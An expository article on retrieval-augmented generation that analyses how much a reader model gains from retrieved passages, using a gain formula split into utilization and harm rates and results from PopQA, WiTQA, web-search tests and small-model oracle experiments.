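# How the quality of retrieval-augmented answers depends on the language model that reads the passages

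## What the reader does, and how the benefit of retrieval is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model and a collection of documents. A search component, the retriever, selects passages that seem relevant to the question. A language model, the reader, receives the question and those passages and writes the answer. The reader can thus answer from documents that were not in its training data, such as this morning's news or a company's internal files.

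Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined a retriever that searched 21 million Wikipedia passages with BART-large, a language model with 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their system correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard test of factual knowledge. T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters that answered without any documents, reached 36.6% at best, so retrieval more than made up for a large difference in size. These results left open how much the answer depends on the reader once retrieval is in place, and whether a strong reader gains more or less from the same passages than a weak one.

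### One question through the system

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure. Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into short chunks and runs each through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The stored chunks are called the datastore. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers, and the retriever ranks the chunks by their similarity to the question and keeps the top few, often five or ten.

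Suppose one of the top five passages covers the early concerts of Oasis and names the club, while the other four cover the club's building and its other acts. Those four are distractors, which are passages related to the question's subject that do not help to answer it. The system puts the question and all five passages into one prompt, from which the reader generates an answer.

The reader may also have learned the fact in training. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone, and a closed-book test measures it by asking the question without any passages. An ordinary RAG answer mixes this knowledge with information from the retrieved passages. On Natural Questions items where no retrieved passage contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still got 11.8% right.

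Wrong answers are also ambiguous, since either the retriever or the reader may be at fault. Experimenters therefore use oracle passages, chosen because they contain the answer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) put a passage containing the accepted answer at the top of the list. Matching words in this way is a weaker guarantee than sufficient context, meaning text with enough information to support a definite answer, because a passage can mention Oasis without mentioning the Boardwalk.

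The opposite control is to remove parametric knowledge, which *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) did by using questions about Aventuria, an invented world. Without retrieval, the smaller and larger models scored 1.335 and 1.323, both near the bottom of the rating scale and not significantly different. The larger model's mistakes were better informed, however, since it named things that exist elsewhere in Aventuria.

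### What makes a reader stronger

"Stronger" can mean at least four things, and they do not always move together.

One reader may have more parameters than another. Calderon and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemma 3 models could reproduce 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Even when given the original text leading up to each fact, the model with 1 billion parameters failed on 85% of them, and the model with 27 billion failed on 23%. A reader may also have been trained on more, better or more recent text, which changes what it can state at any given size.

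Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, also strengthens the reader. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) calls a model "base" before this training and "instruct" after it. The effect can be large. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), training on written instructions raised one GPT-style reader's score on Natural Questions from 24.4% to 29.8%, with retrieval in both cases and no change in model size.

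Finally, a reader may reason at greater length before it answers. This can help it use the passages, and it also improves its recall from memory. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, a group of leading models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly, but only 11–12% when reasoning first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes part of this improvement to priming, in which writing down related facts makes it easier for a model to produce the right one. More reasoning does not always help when the reader has the passages, though. In the Aventuria experiment, the readers received their highest ratings with reasoning disabled.

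Two models from different companies usually differ in all these respects at once, so a gap between them has no single explanation. Models of one family share most of their training data and methods and differ mainly in size, which makes the comparison cleaner, though not perfectly clean. When Pandey sorted the failures of three Qwen2.5 models on oracle passages, refusals made up 20% of them at 1.5 billion parameters, 7% at 3 billion and 24% at 7 billion. Size alone is unlikely to explain this fall and rise, which Pandey attributes to differences in post-training.

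The passages also have to stay the same when readers are compared. In systems that let the reader ask for another search, changing the reader changes the passages. In *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026), a test of a memory search engine, the stronger reader judged its evidence insufficient more than twice as often as the weaker one and so answered from 40% more material, which accounted for part of its better score.

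### The retrieval gain

Ask a reader the same questions twice, once alone and once with passages. Let *s* be its closed-book accuracy, the share it answers correctly alone. Of the questions it misses alone, it gets a share *u* right with the passages; this is the utilization rate. Of the questions it gets right alone, it gets a share *h* wrong with the passages; this is the harm rate. Accuracy with retrieval is then

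*A* = *s*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *s*)*u*

and subtracting *s* gives the retrieval gain:

*G* = (1 − *s*)*u* − *sh*

The first term measures the repairs and the second measures the damage. Pandey computes the net effect of retrieval from the same split. For a memory trained into the model, *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) computes an equivalent from counts, subtracting harms from corrections and dividing the result by the number of questions.

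The numbers in the following table are invented and describe two readers that receive ordinary search results, which may or may not contain the answer.

| Invented case | *s* | *u* | *h* | Gain in points | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reader, familiar questions | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 26 | 46% |
| Strong reader, familiar questions | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 25 | 85% |
| Weak reader, obscure questions | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 36.5 | 41.5% |
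| Strong reader, obscure questions | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 62.5 | 72.5% |

On familiar questions, the strong reader uses passages far better than the weak reader. With passages, it corrects 70% of the answers it would otherwise get wrong, compared with 40% for the weak reader, and it gets wrong 5% of those it would otherwise get right, compared with 30%. Yet retrieval raises its accuracy by 25 points, one less than the weak reader's 26, because without passages it gets only 40 of every 100 questions wrong, while the weak reader gets 80 wrong.

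In the formula, if *u* and *h* stay fixed, each extra point of closed-book accuracy lowers the gain by *u* + *h* points. If the weak reader had the strong one's memory but read as before, its gain would fall by 28 points, from +26 to −2. If it then also read as well as the strong reader, its gain would rise by 27 points. On obscure questions, neither reader has much in memory, so the difference between their gains reflects almost the full difference in reading.

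Retrieval can also lower accuracy overall. The gain is positive only if *u*/*h* exceeds *s*/(1 − *s*), a condition that is harder to meet when closed-book accuracy is higher. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 75.7% alone and between 68.6% and 72.3% with passages from various collections. A reader that scores 75.7% alone needs a utilization rate more than three times its harm rate to break even.

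A passage can do harm only where the reader was right without it, so the harm rate *h* is calculated from those questions alone. A weak reader may have few of them, which makes the estimate imprecise. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of stored notes for AI agents, reports a harm rate of 12.5% based on 16 cases, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 36%.

The utilization rate *u* is hard to compare between readers because each reader's rate comes from a different set of questions. A strong reader answers the easier questions from memory, so the ones it misses are likely harder than those a weak reader misses. A lower *u* for the stronger reader therefore need not mean that it reads worse. Comparing the two on questions that both miss without retrieval would remove most of this problem.

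### The ceiling, and three ways to report a gain

Retrieval can raise a reader's accuracy by at most 1 − *s*, the share of questions it gets wrong without passages. This limit has fallen quickly on well-known tests. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, from memory, so retrieval could add at most 27.9 points.

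Papers report gains in points, as a ratio of the two accuracies, or as a share of the remaining errors. In *CUE-R* (2026), Qwen-3 8B, a small model from 2025, answered 22% of 200 questions correctly without retrieval and 58% with it. That is a gain of 36 points, 2.6 times as many correct answers, or 46% of the errors removed. The ratio favors readers that start low: the invented weak reader more than doubles its score on familiar questions, while the strong one improves by a factor of 1.4. The share of errors removed reverses the order, with 32.5% for the weak reader and 62.5% for the strong one. This share equals *G*/(1 − *s*), which is *u* when there is no harm, so it is the closest of the three to a measure of how well the reader reads.

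Measuring the benefit of retrieval in percentage points or as the share of errors removed can change which model appears to gain more. In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) gave five models the same retrieved context for questions about materials-science software. GPT-4.1 rose from 83% to 96–97%, and the newer Gemini 3.0 rose from 90% to 98.7%. GPT-4.1 gained more points, but retrieval removed about 80% of its errors and 87% of Gemini's. An early finding in *RA-DIT* (2023) that smaller models improved most with retrieval is also hard to interpret, because the ceiling on scores can produce that pattern by leaving stronger models less room to improve.

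Strong models sometimes gain little from retrieval even when their scores are far from the maximum. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on 250 expert questions about inertial confinement fusion, scored by rubric out of 100. With retrieval, Gemma 4's score rose from 34.7 to between 48.5 and 49.4. GPT-5.4's score went from 63.2 to at most 64.5, a difference within statistical error, although it had almost 37 points left to gain. One plausible reason is that about half of the questions require a calculation or a derivation, and passages may add little to what a strong model already has for answering them.

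### Scoring the answers

Measuring any of these quantities requires deciding which answers are correct. The oldest automatic rule is exact match, which requires an answer to be identical to an accepted one after a program lowercases the text and removes punctuation and articles. For example, if the only accepted answer is "Oasis", then "The band was Oasis" fails.

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is calculated as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of words in the reader's answer that occur in the accepted answer, and recall *R* is the share of words in the accepted answer that occur in the reader's. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) illustrates how F1 penalizes a correct answer for extra words. If the accepted answer is "Sweden", then "The country is Sweden" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, so it scores 0.40. With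 GPT-4o-mini as the model throughout, changing only the wording of the prompt raised average F1 on one test from 18.7% to 52.9%.

The third method gives the question, the accepted answer and the reader's answer to another language model, which marks the answer correct or incorrect. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods with human judgments of 1,288 answers. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best grading model. For answers that were job titles, the correlation for grading dropped to 0.35. But exact match can rank two readers in the wrong order. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, exact match scored Qwen 2 7B at 41.2% and the much larger Qwen 2 72B at 38.4%, while the grading model scored them at 82.4% and 91.5%.

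That reversal matters for any claim about reader strength, because a wordier reader loses points under exact match however well it reads. If passages make a reader wordier, its correct answers can be marked wrong, and retrieval appears to hurt. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that most exact-match failures were correct answers in other words. Some studies report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, instead of scoring answers.

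None of these scores shows where an answer came from. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, answered 54% of questions correctly when its input contained the answer, but it both answered correctly and cited the required sources in only 2% of cases.

Abstention, declining to answer instead of guessing, distorts both scores that the gain compares, the one with retrieval and the one without. According to the *SimpleQA Verified* page of the research group Epoch AI, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when it received them without passages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began telling every model to guess, and the average abstention rate among the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Without such an instruction, a cautious model has a low *s* and seems to have much to gain from retrieval. *The FACTS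 Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 mini a score of 16.0% on closed-book questions, but the model declined two thirds of them and was right on about half of those it tried.

When the reader has passages, refusals distort the measurement in the opposite direction. In *MuninAI* (2026), two recent Qwen readers lost 21 and 18 points when they received five retrieved abstracts. If the relevant document was not among the abstracts, these readers tended to decline questions they would otherwise have attempted from memory. A refusal counts towards *h* if the reader was right without passages, just as a false answer would.

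## Well-known and obscure facts: the PopQA and WiTQA experiments

The claim that retrieval helps larger models less goes back to *When Not to Trust Language Models*, by Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023). They suspected that language models learn facts that appear often on the web but miss those that appear rarely. Natural Questions could not test this well because most of its questions concern well-known subjects, so they built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions whose subjects range from famous to almost unknown.

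### PopQA

Each PopQA question starts from an entry in Wikidata, a database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. An entry has a subject, a relation and an object, for example "Shohei Ohtani, sport, baseball". A template for each of 16 relations turns the entry into a question, here "What sport does Shohei Ohtani play?" A model's answer counts as correct if it contains any object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation. Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. A random sample would have contained few famous subjects, so they gave these more weight.

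The PopQA experiments covered ten models, none newer than 2022: four OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, four GPT-Neo models with 1.3 to 20 billion, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Without passages, GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly and the largest GPT-Neo 25%. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects, those with more than 10,000 page views a month. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and GPT-3 scored 19%. These scores include some correct guesses, since a person's name often gives away a nationality, and models asked for the color of something often answered "red".

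Mallen and colleagues then gave each model one Wikipedia paragraph along with the question. They chose it with either BM25, a retriever that matches words, or Contriever, which compares embeddings. With Contriever's paragraphs, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-3 without retrieval. GPT-3 gained only 7 points. Retrieval clearly helped GPT-3 on obscure subjects, but on popular ones it did as well or better without it.

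The gain was small because the retrieved paragraph corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of the questions but made a correct answer wrong on 10%. An accepted answer appeared in 42% of all the paragraphs, in 88% of those that helped and in 14% of those that did harm. The harmful paragraphs were often about the wrong thing, such as another person with the same name.

### Retrieving only for obscure subjects

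Based on these results, Mallen and colleagues proposed a simple rule called adaptive retrieval, under which the system retrieves passages only if the subject's page views fall below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each relation, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on three quarters of the questions and testing it on the remaining quarter.

The best result, 46.5%, came from combining Contriever with GenRead, a technique in which the model writes a background passage from memory and then answers from it. That score was 5.3 points above GPT-3's best result without the rule.

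Adaptive retrieval also saved money. Answering 1,000 questions with GPT-3 cost $0.46 without retrieval and $3.08 with Contriever's paragraphs, because each paragraph made the input much longer. With BM25, adaptive retrieval fetched paragraphs for only 40% of GPT-3's questions and cut the cost by about half. It saved 15% on EntityQuestions, an older set in which most subjects are obscure. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters benefited little, since at their best thresholds almost every question still required retrieval.

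The rule is hard to apply outside such a test because real questions are not labeled with a subject and relation. In today's commercial systems, the model itself usually determines whether to search.

### WiTQA

Page views measure how well known a subject is, but facts about a famous person can still be obscure. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, therefore built WiTQA, which has 14,837 questions covering 32 relations. For each question, they counted how often the subject appears in facts extracted from Wikipedia's article summaries, and how often it appears there with the relation in question. About two thirds of PopQA's questions concern subject-relation pairs that never occur in those summaries. WiTQA samples evenly across the range, from pairs that occur fewer than five times to those that occur more than 1,000 times.

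Every question also comes with an oracle passage, which a separate model chose as the strongest support for the fact. GPT-3.5 wrote the question from this passage and wrote it again if it could not answer the question from the passage. Human annotators rewrote the 743 questions that still failed the checks after three rounds.

The ten readers were four Flan-T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, three Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier. Each answered first without any passage and then with the passage that a retriever ranked first.

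Ordinary retrieval raised the accuracy of small and medium models by as much as 49.2%. Llama-2 and the GPT models gained less and sometimes lost accuracy. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered without retrieval that George H. W. Bush was educated at Yale. It changed its answer to Texas A&M University when BM25 retrieved a passage about his presidential library, which stands on that university's campus. Retrieval also corrected GPT-3.5's guess that the novelist Ellen Litman was educated at Stanford, changing the answer to the University of Pittsburgh.

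Some of the losses were refusals to answer rather than false answers. When the passage was insufficient, the GPT models often replied that it did not provide the information, and Llama-2 sometimes did the same. A user might prefer a refusal to a guess, but refusals count as errors, so the negative gains partly reflect caution rather than misplaced trust in the passage.

Splitting the questions by both counts refines the PopQA result. When the subject and the pair were both common, the GPT models scored above 80% from memory, and only small models needed retrieval. When both were rare, retrieval helped every model. Large models could recall common relations of rare subjects, which would have counted as obscure under PopQA's measure. For rare relations of common subjects, BM25 found a passage containing the answer less than 60% of the time, because many passages mention the subject but few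 mention the fact.

In all four groups, GTR and BGE, two retrievers trained on questions about Wikipedia, found a passage containing the answer more often than any of the models recalled the answer. The advantage of memory over retrieval on popular facts is therefore partly a result of using BM25, a retriever that needs no training.

Every model improved with the oracle passage, and even the smallest, Flan-T5-small with 60 million parameters, reached 78.1%. Its remaining errors suggest shallow reading. For example, one passage described Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Mary White and the mother of John and Charles Wesley. When asked for Charles Wesley's mother, the model answered Mary White. Maekawa and colleagues observed that small models tend to pick a name that appears near words from the question.

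The 78.1% is still surprisingly high for so small a model, but the task was easy because the passages averaged only 214 characters and the questions came from them. Mallen and colleagues had left the related T5 models out of their study because their training included question answering, which probably helped here too. Small general-purpose models may do much worse, and Pandey tested this directly in 2026 with oracle passages.

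Maekawa and colleagues also tried a version of adaptive retrieval that uses both counts. It raised the accuracy of the three largest readers by 7.7% to 10.1%. GPT-4 used retrieval for 27.7% of the questions and Llama-2-70B for 43.0%.

### Where the smaller gains came from

A strong reader might gain less from retrieval because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose, and the gain formula separates these two effects. In Mallen and colleagues' counts, GPT-3's closed-book accuracy *s* was 35%. For every 100 questions, retrieval corrected 17 of the 65 that GPT-3 missed alone, so *u* was 26%, and spoiled 10 of the 35 it had right, so *h* was 29%. The utilization rate *u* was low mostly because of the retriever, since only 42% of the paragraphs contained an accepted answer.

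A reader with the same *u* and *h* that answers only 15% of questions correctly from memory would gain 18 points from retrieval instead of 7, with 22 answers in every hundred repaired and 4 spoiled. GPT-3 gains 11 points less than this reader, about 5 because it has fewer wrong answers to repair and 6 because it has more right answers to spoil. Retrieval can therefore do more damage to a stronger reader even if the harm rate stays the same. At GPT-3's rates, retrieval stops helping once closed-book accuracy passes about 48%, which fits the finding that it was useless or harmful on popular subjects.

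In 86% of the cases where GPT-3 answered correctly on its own but incorrectly with retrieval, the retrieved paragraph did not contain an accepted answer. A better retriever would therefore have prevented much of the harm without any change to the language model.

WiTQA shows more clearly that retrieval can do harm. Where Llama-2 and the GPT models lost accuracy with retrieval, it must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Higher closed-book accuracy alone cannot explain these losses, because it can only shrink the gain towards zero. The same models improved with oracle passages, so the losses again depended on which passages the retriever found.

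### Newer models with and without search

More recent tests let the model search the web, so they measure the model and its search tool together. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested four models on 783 questions about facts from before May 2024, which the models could in principle have learned in training. Each model answered once without search and once with the option of up to two searches. The results come from an updated version with runs from August 2026.

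Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), a commercial evaluation published the same month, tested four models on 1,329 questions about news from May to December 2025. All four used the same search service, but each wrote its own queries. The first four rows of the table below come from Kale's test, and the last four come from Braintrust's.

| Questions | Model | Without search | With search | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
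|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older facts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 33.3 | 57% |
| Older facts | GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 32.3 | 68% |
| Older facts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 13.7 | 51% |
| Older facts | GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 15.2 | 62% |
| News | GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% | 76.4 | 79% |
| News | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% | 72.6 | 79% |
| News | Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% | 54.5 | 72% |
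| News | GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% | 34.1 | 69% |

Stronger models still gain fewer points from retrieval, but now mainly because they make fewer closed-book errors. On the older facts, the gain fell by 19.6 points from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If retrieval had removed the same share of errors for Sonnet as for Haiku, the gain would still have fallen by 18 points. By the same calculation, having fewer errors to correct accounts for 15.7 points of the 17.1-point drop from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5. In both families, higher closed-book accuracy explains about nine tenths of the decline. The rest could be harm from retrieval, or it could arise because the questions that strong models miss are harder.

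On the 681 of Kale's questions where it searched, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have answered 36% correctly without searching, almost exactly GPT-3's closed-book accuracy on PopQA. Search corrected 67% of Haiku's wrong answers and spoiled 14% of its right ones, for a gain of 38 points. The corresponding figures for GPT-3 were 26%, 29% and 7 points. The questions and search tools also differed, so the better model is not the only possible reason for the larger gain. Still, closed-book accuracy alone does not determine how much a reader gains. The corresponding counts for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 are inconsistent with their overall scores, so they cannot show whether harm rates rise or fall as models get stronger.

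For obscure facts, the best evidence comes from SimpleQA and its cleaned-up version, SimpleQA Verified. Tavily, a company that sells web search for AI systems, reported that GPT-4.1 scored 93.3% on SimpleQA when it answered only from search results, about 52 points higher than without search. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that models scored nearly perfectly on their version when they could use tools. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.3% and GPT-5 scored 50.9%, so near-perfect scores would mean gains of roughly 45 and 50 points. Gemini 3 Pro has less room to gain because it scores higher without tools.

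The choice of questions affects these figures. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. This lowers closed-book scores and leaves more room for search to help. Older tests can have the opposite problem. *DeepStress* (2026) found evidence that current models can answer many HotpotQA questions from memory, and it advises against using HotpotQA to evaluate search systems without a closed-book comparison.

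Even for obscure facts, retrieval helps a lot only if the search succeeds. While building the FACTS benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues wrote 932 questions that each require two facts about little-known subjects, such as "In which month did a regulator grant a special status to the drug with this database number?" The Gemini models available at the time scored about 30% on such questions without search and 38% with it.

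The finished FACTS benchmarks test memory and search on different questions, so the difference between the two scores does not measure the gain from retrieval. Across 15 models from 2025, scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% on the memory test and from 60.0% to 83.8% on the search test, where every model used the same search engine. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest memory score but scored higher on the search test (67.3%) than Gemini 2.5 Pro (63.9%), which had the second-highest memory score.

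Search can add the most on recent facts. In Braintrust's test, GPT-5.6 Terra gained 53.0 points from search on events eight to nine months old and 17.9 points on events 14 to 16 months old. Its accuracy with search was similar for old and new events, but without search it scored 64% on events from May and 34% on those from December. GLM-5.2 had almost none of this news in memory, and its gain changed less, from 80.6 to 71.4 points. The measured gain from search therefore depends heavily on the age of the events, and any single figure will go out of date as newer models train on later text.

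Kale also asked 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training ended. No model got any of these right without searching, so each model's gain from search equaled its accuracy with search, which was 60.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 66.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 68.4% for GPT-5 mini and 71.4% for GPT-5. Here the stronger model in each family gained slightly more, although the differences are within the margins of error.

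Much the same should hold for private documents, since a model cannot recall a company file that was not in its training data. None of these tests used private documents, although the questions about the invented world of Aventuria are a close substitute. With closed-book accuracy near zero, the gain from retrieval depends on how well the system finds the right text and how well the reader uses it.

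In Kale's test, the models had more trouble finding the right text than using it. Two annotators examined failed searches on the changed facts, and in only 7–16% of them had the model found the right information but failed to use it. In the rest, the model had failed to write a good query or find a reliable source. When Kale replaced the built-in search with a simple procedure that summarized the top two Google results, every model's accuracy rose by 19 to 25 points, to between 85.3% and 90.9%. The gap between the best and worst models was smaller, at under 11 points with either kind of search.

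## Small readers given passages that hold the answer

With WiTQA's oracle passages, even Flan-T5-small looked like a competent reader, but those passages were short and the questions came from them. Pandey instead took questions from existing tests and found that readers with up to 7 billion parameters missed most of the answers their passages contained. Pandey concluded that readers of this size cannot make good use of retrieved text, so a better retriever would not help them much. If that is right, retrieval is poorly suited to the phones and private servers where people most want to run small models.

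### The experiment

Pandey tested five models from 2024: SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The first four ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Llama ran uncompressed, but only on 200 questions and without oracle passages.

Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. The datastore held 500,000 passages of 100 words each, about 2% of English Wikipedia. For 756 of the questions, it included an oracle passage, meaning one that contained an accepted answer. The main results cover only those questions.

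A question counted as "known" to a model if the model's answer without passages was an exact match, and as "unknown" otherwise. The unknown questions therefore give *u*, and the known ones give *h*. In the table, "ordinary" means the results of an embedding-based retriever.

| Reader | Known (*s*) | *u*, ordinary | *u*, oracle | *h*, ordinary | *h*, oracle | Gain, ordinary | Gain, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
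| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 64.0% | 57.0% | −1.6 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 53.6% | 45.6% | −1.9 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 51.2% | 41.6% | −3.0 | +4.2 |

SmolLM2 answered none of its unknown questions and lost all of its known ones, of which there were only 11.

The gains follow from the formula for the retrieval gain. For the 7B model, ordinary retrieval gives

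0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 points

and oracle passages give

0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 ≈ +4.2 points.

The oracle gain hardly changes with model size, although the 7B model was better than the 1.5B model on both rates. If the 7B model had had the smaller model's closed-book accuracy of 9.0%, its rates would have produced a gain of 9.5 points. Its closed-book accuracy was higher, so the gain was only 4.2 points.

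The figures for ordinary retrieval are negative partly because the datastore was small. The retriever placed a passage containing an accepted answer among its top five for only 28.2% of the Natural Questions items and 20.8% of the HotpotQA items.

### How the readers failed

Pandey automatically sorted 2,588 wrong answers to questions with oracle passages by type of failure. The most common type was an answer with no meaningful overlap with the passage, which made up all of SmolLM2's failures and 61% to 73% of each Qwen model's. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, Qwen2.5-3B described it as a body of water. In 8% of its failures, the 3B model picked the wrong name from the passage, such as naming Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*. In another 8%, its answer was correct but too long for exact match, or matched only in part.

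Pandey also tested whether the wording of the prompt caused the losses. Qwen2.5-3B answered 200 questions with ordinary search results under three prompts. The first told it to answer from the context, the second told it to use the context only if it helped, and the third simply added the passages as reference material. It scored 12.0%, 12.5% and 9.0%, compared with 19.5% without passages. Even on questions where the passages contained an accepted answer, its best score with them was 28.6%, compared with 37.1% without.

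### Did the oracle passages answer the questions?

Many oracle passages probably contained the words of the answer without answering the question, because the datastore was too small to include the source articles for most questions. Pandey sampled Wikipedia articles by title and kept about one in 50. At that rate, the datastore would include the source article for about 10 of the 500 Natural Questions items. HotpotQA questions usually need two articles, and the chance that both were kept is about 1 in 2,500. Yet three quarters of all questions had an oracle passage. Some of those passages may have come from other articles that state the same fact.

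If some passages contained the words of the expected answer without answering the question, some of the recorded failures were reasonable answers. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, Qwen2.5-3B replied that it could not tell from the context. Pandey counted this as a failure because the passage contained the name Andrew Lloyd Webber. But if the passage mentioned him only in connection with a different musical, the reply was correct. Likewise, an answer that shares nothing with an irrelevant passage doesn't show that the model read poorly.

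Something other than reading ability was probably also holding the scores down. The 7B model answered 16.9% of its unknown HotpotQA questions but only 12.5% of those from Natural Questions, although a single passage should rarely be enough to answer a HotpotQA question. Pandey suggests that HotpotQA's answers are more distinctive and so easier to spot. Utilization rose very slowly with size. If it kept rising as it did from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a reader would need nearly a quadrillion parameters to reach 50%.

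Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally. Removing the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed the results by at most one point, but this check would reveal little if most passages had the same problem.

Exact match lowered the scores further. When Pandey counted the long and partly matching answers as correct, the 7B model's utilization rate rose from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact match can also inflate the harm rate if passages make correct answers wordier.

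The harm rate is also too high because Pandey counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in a single run. When a model's answer is uncertain, any change to the prompt can change it, even if the new text contains no information. Such changes can only lower the score on the known set, which starts at 100%, and can only raise the score on the unknown set, which starts at zero. These errors tend to cancel in the overall gain of 4.2 points, so that figure is more reliable than the rate for either set. A second closed-book run with a reworded prompt would have shown how many answers change without any passages.

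### The same readers with better passages

Qwen2.5-7B scored far higher in other experiments, where the passages answered the question. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, gave it the passages that Natural Questions marks as containing the answer. Using a prompt from an older study, they first told the model to answer in at most five tokens (words or parts of words) and to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. They cut off its output after 15 tokens, and it scored 59.6%. When they removed those two instructions, used the model's chat format and allowed 100 tokens, it scored 87.1%. With a differently worded prompt that let the model say it was unsure, it scored 76.1%.

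The prompt mattered even more for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which went from 14.6% to 87.0%. Under the first prompt, it mostly wrote blanks and repeated parts of the instructions.

Mazuryk and colleagues used a more lenient scoring rule than Pandey, marking any output that contained an accepted answer as correct. A reader allowed 100 tokens can copy much of a 100-word passage and so be marked correct without understanding the question. The 87.1% may therefore be too high. But Qwen2.5-7B still scored 59.6% with an output of 15 tokens, which leaves little room for copying.

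*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter grading rule and still found high scores. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,350 questions for it from news articles published around March 22, 2025, which the readers were unlikely to have seen in training. In the open-ended version, each answer was a short phrase copied from the article, and a grading model checked whether the first line of the reader's output was the same phrase, ignoring case and punctuation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.4% without the source article and 89.6% with it, so the article enabled it to answer at least 88% of the questions it had otherwise missed.

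| Experiment | What Qwen2.5-7B received | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | A passage containing the answer's words | Exact match | 22.7% |
| Mazuryk and colleagues | The passage marked in Natural Questions | Output contains the answer | 59.6–87.1% |
| Li and colleagues | The article behind the question | First line equals the answer | 89.6% |

These figures cover known and unknown questions together. Pandey's 22.7% is the closed-book accuracy of 18.5% plus the gain of 4.2 points.

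The difference in passages is the most likely reason for most of the gap. Strict scoring alone cannot explain it, because Li and colleagues' rule was nearly as strict as exact match. But their questions were easier, since a model wrote them from the article and copied the answers from it. Prompts and output limits can also matter a great deal, as the 27-point range in Mazuryk and colleagues' results shows.

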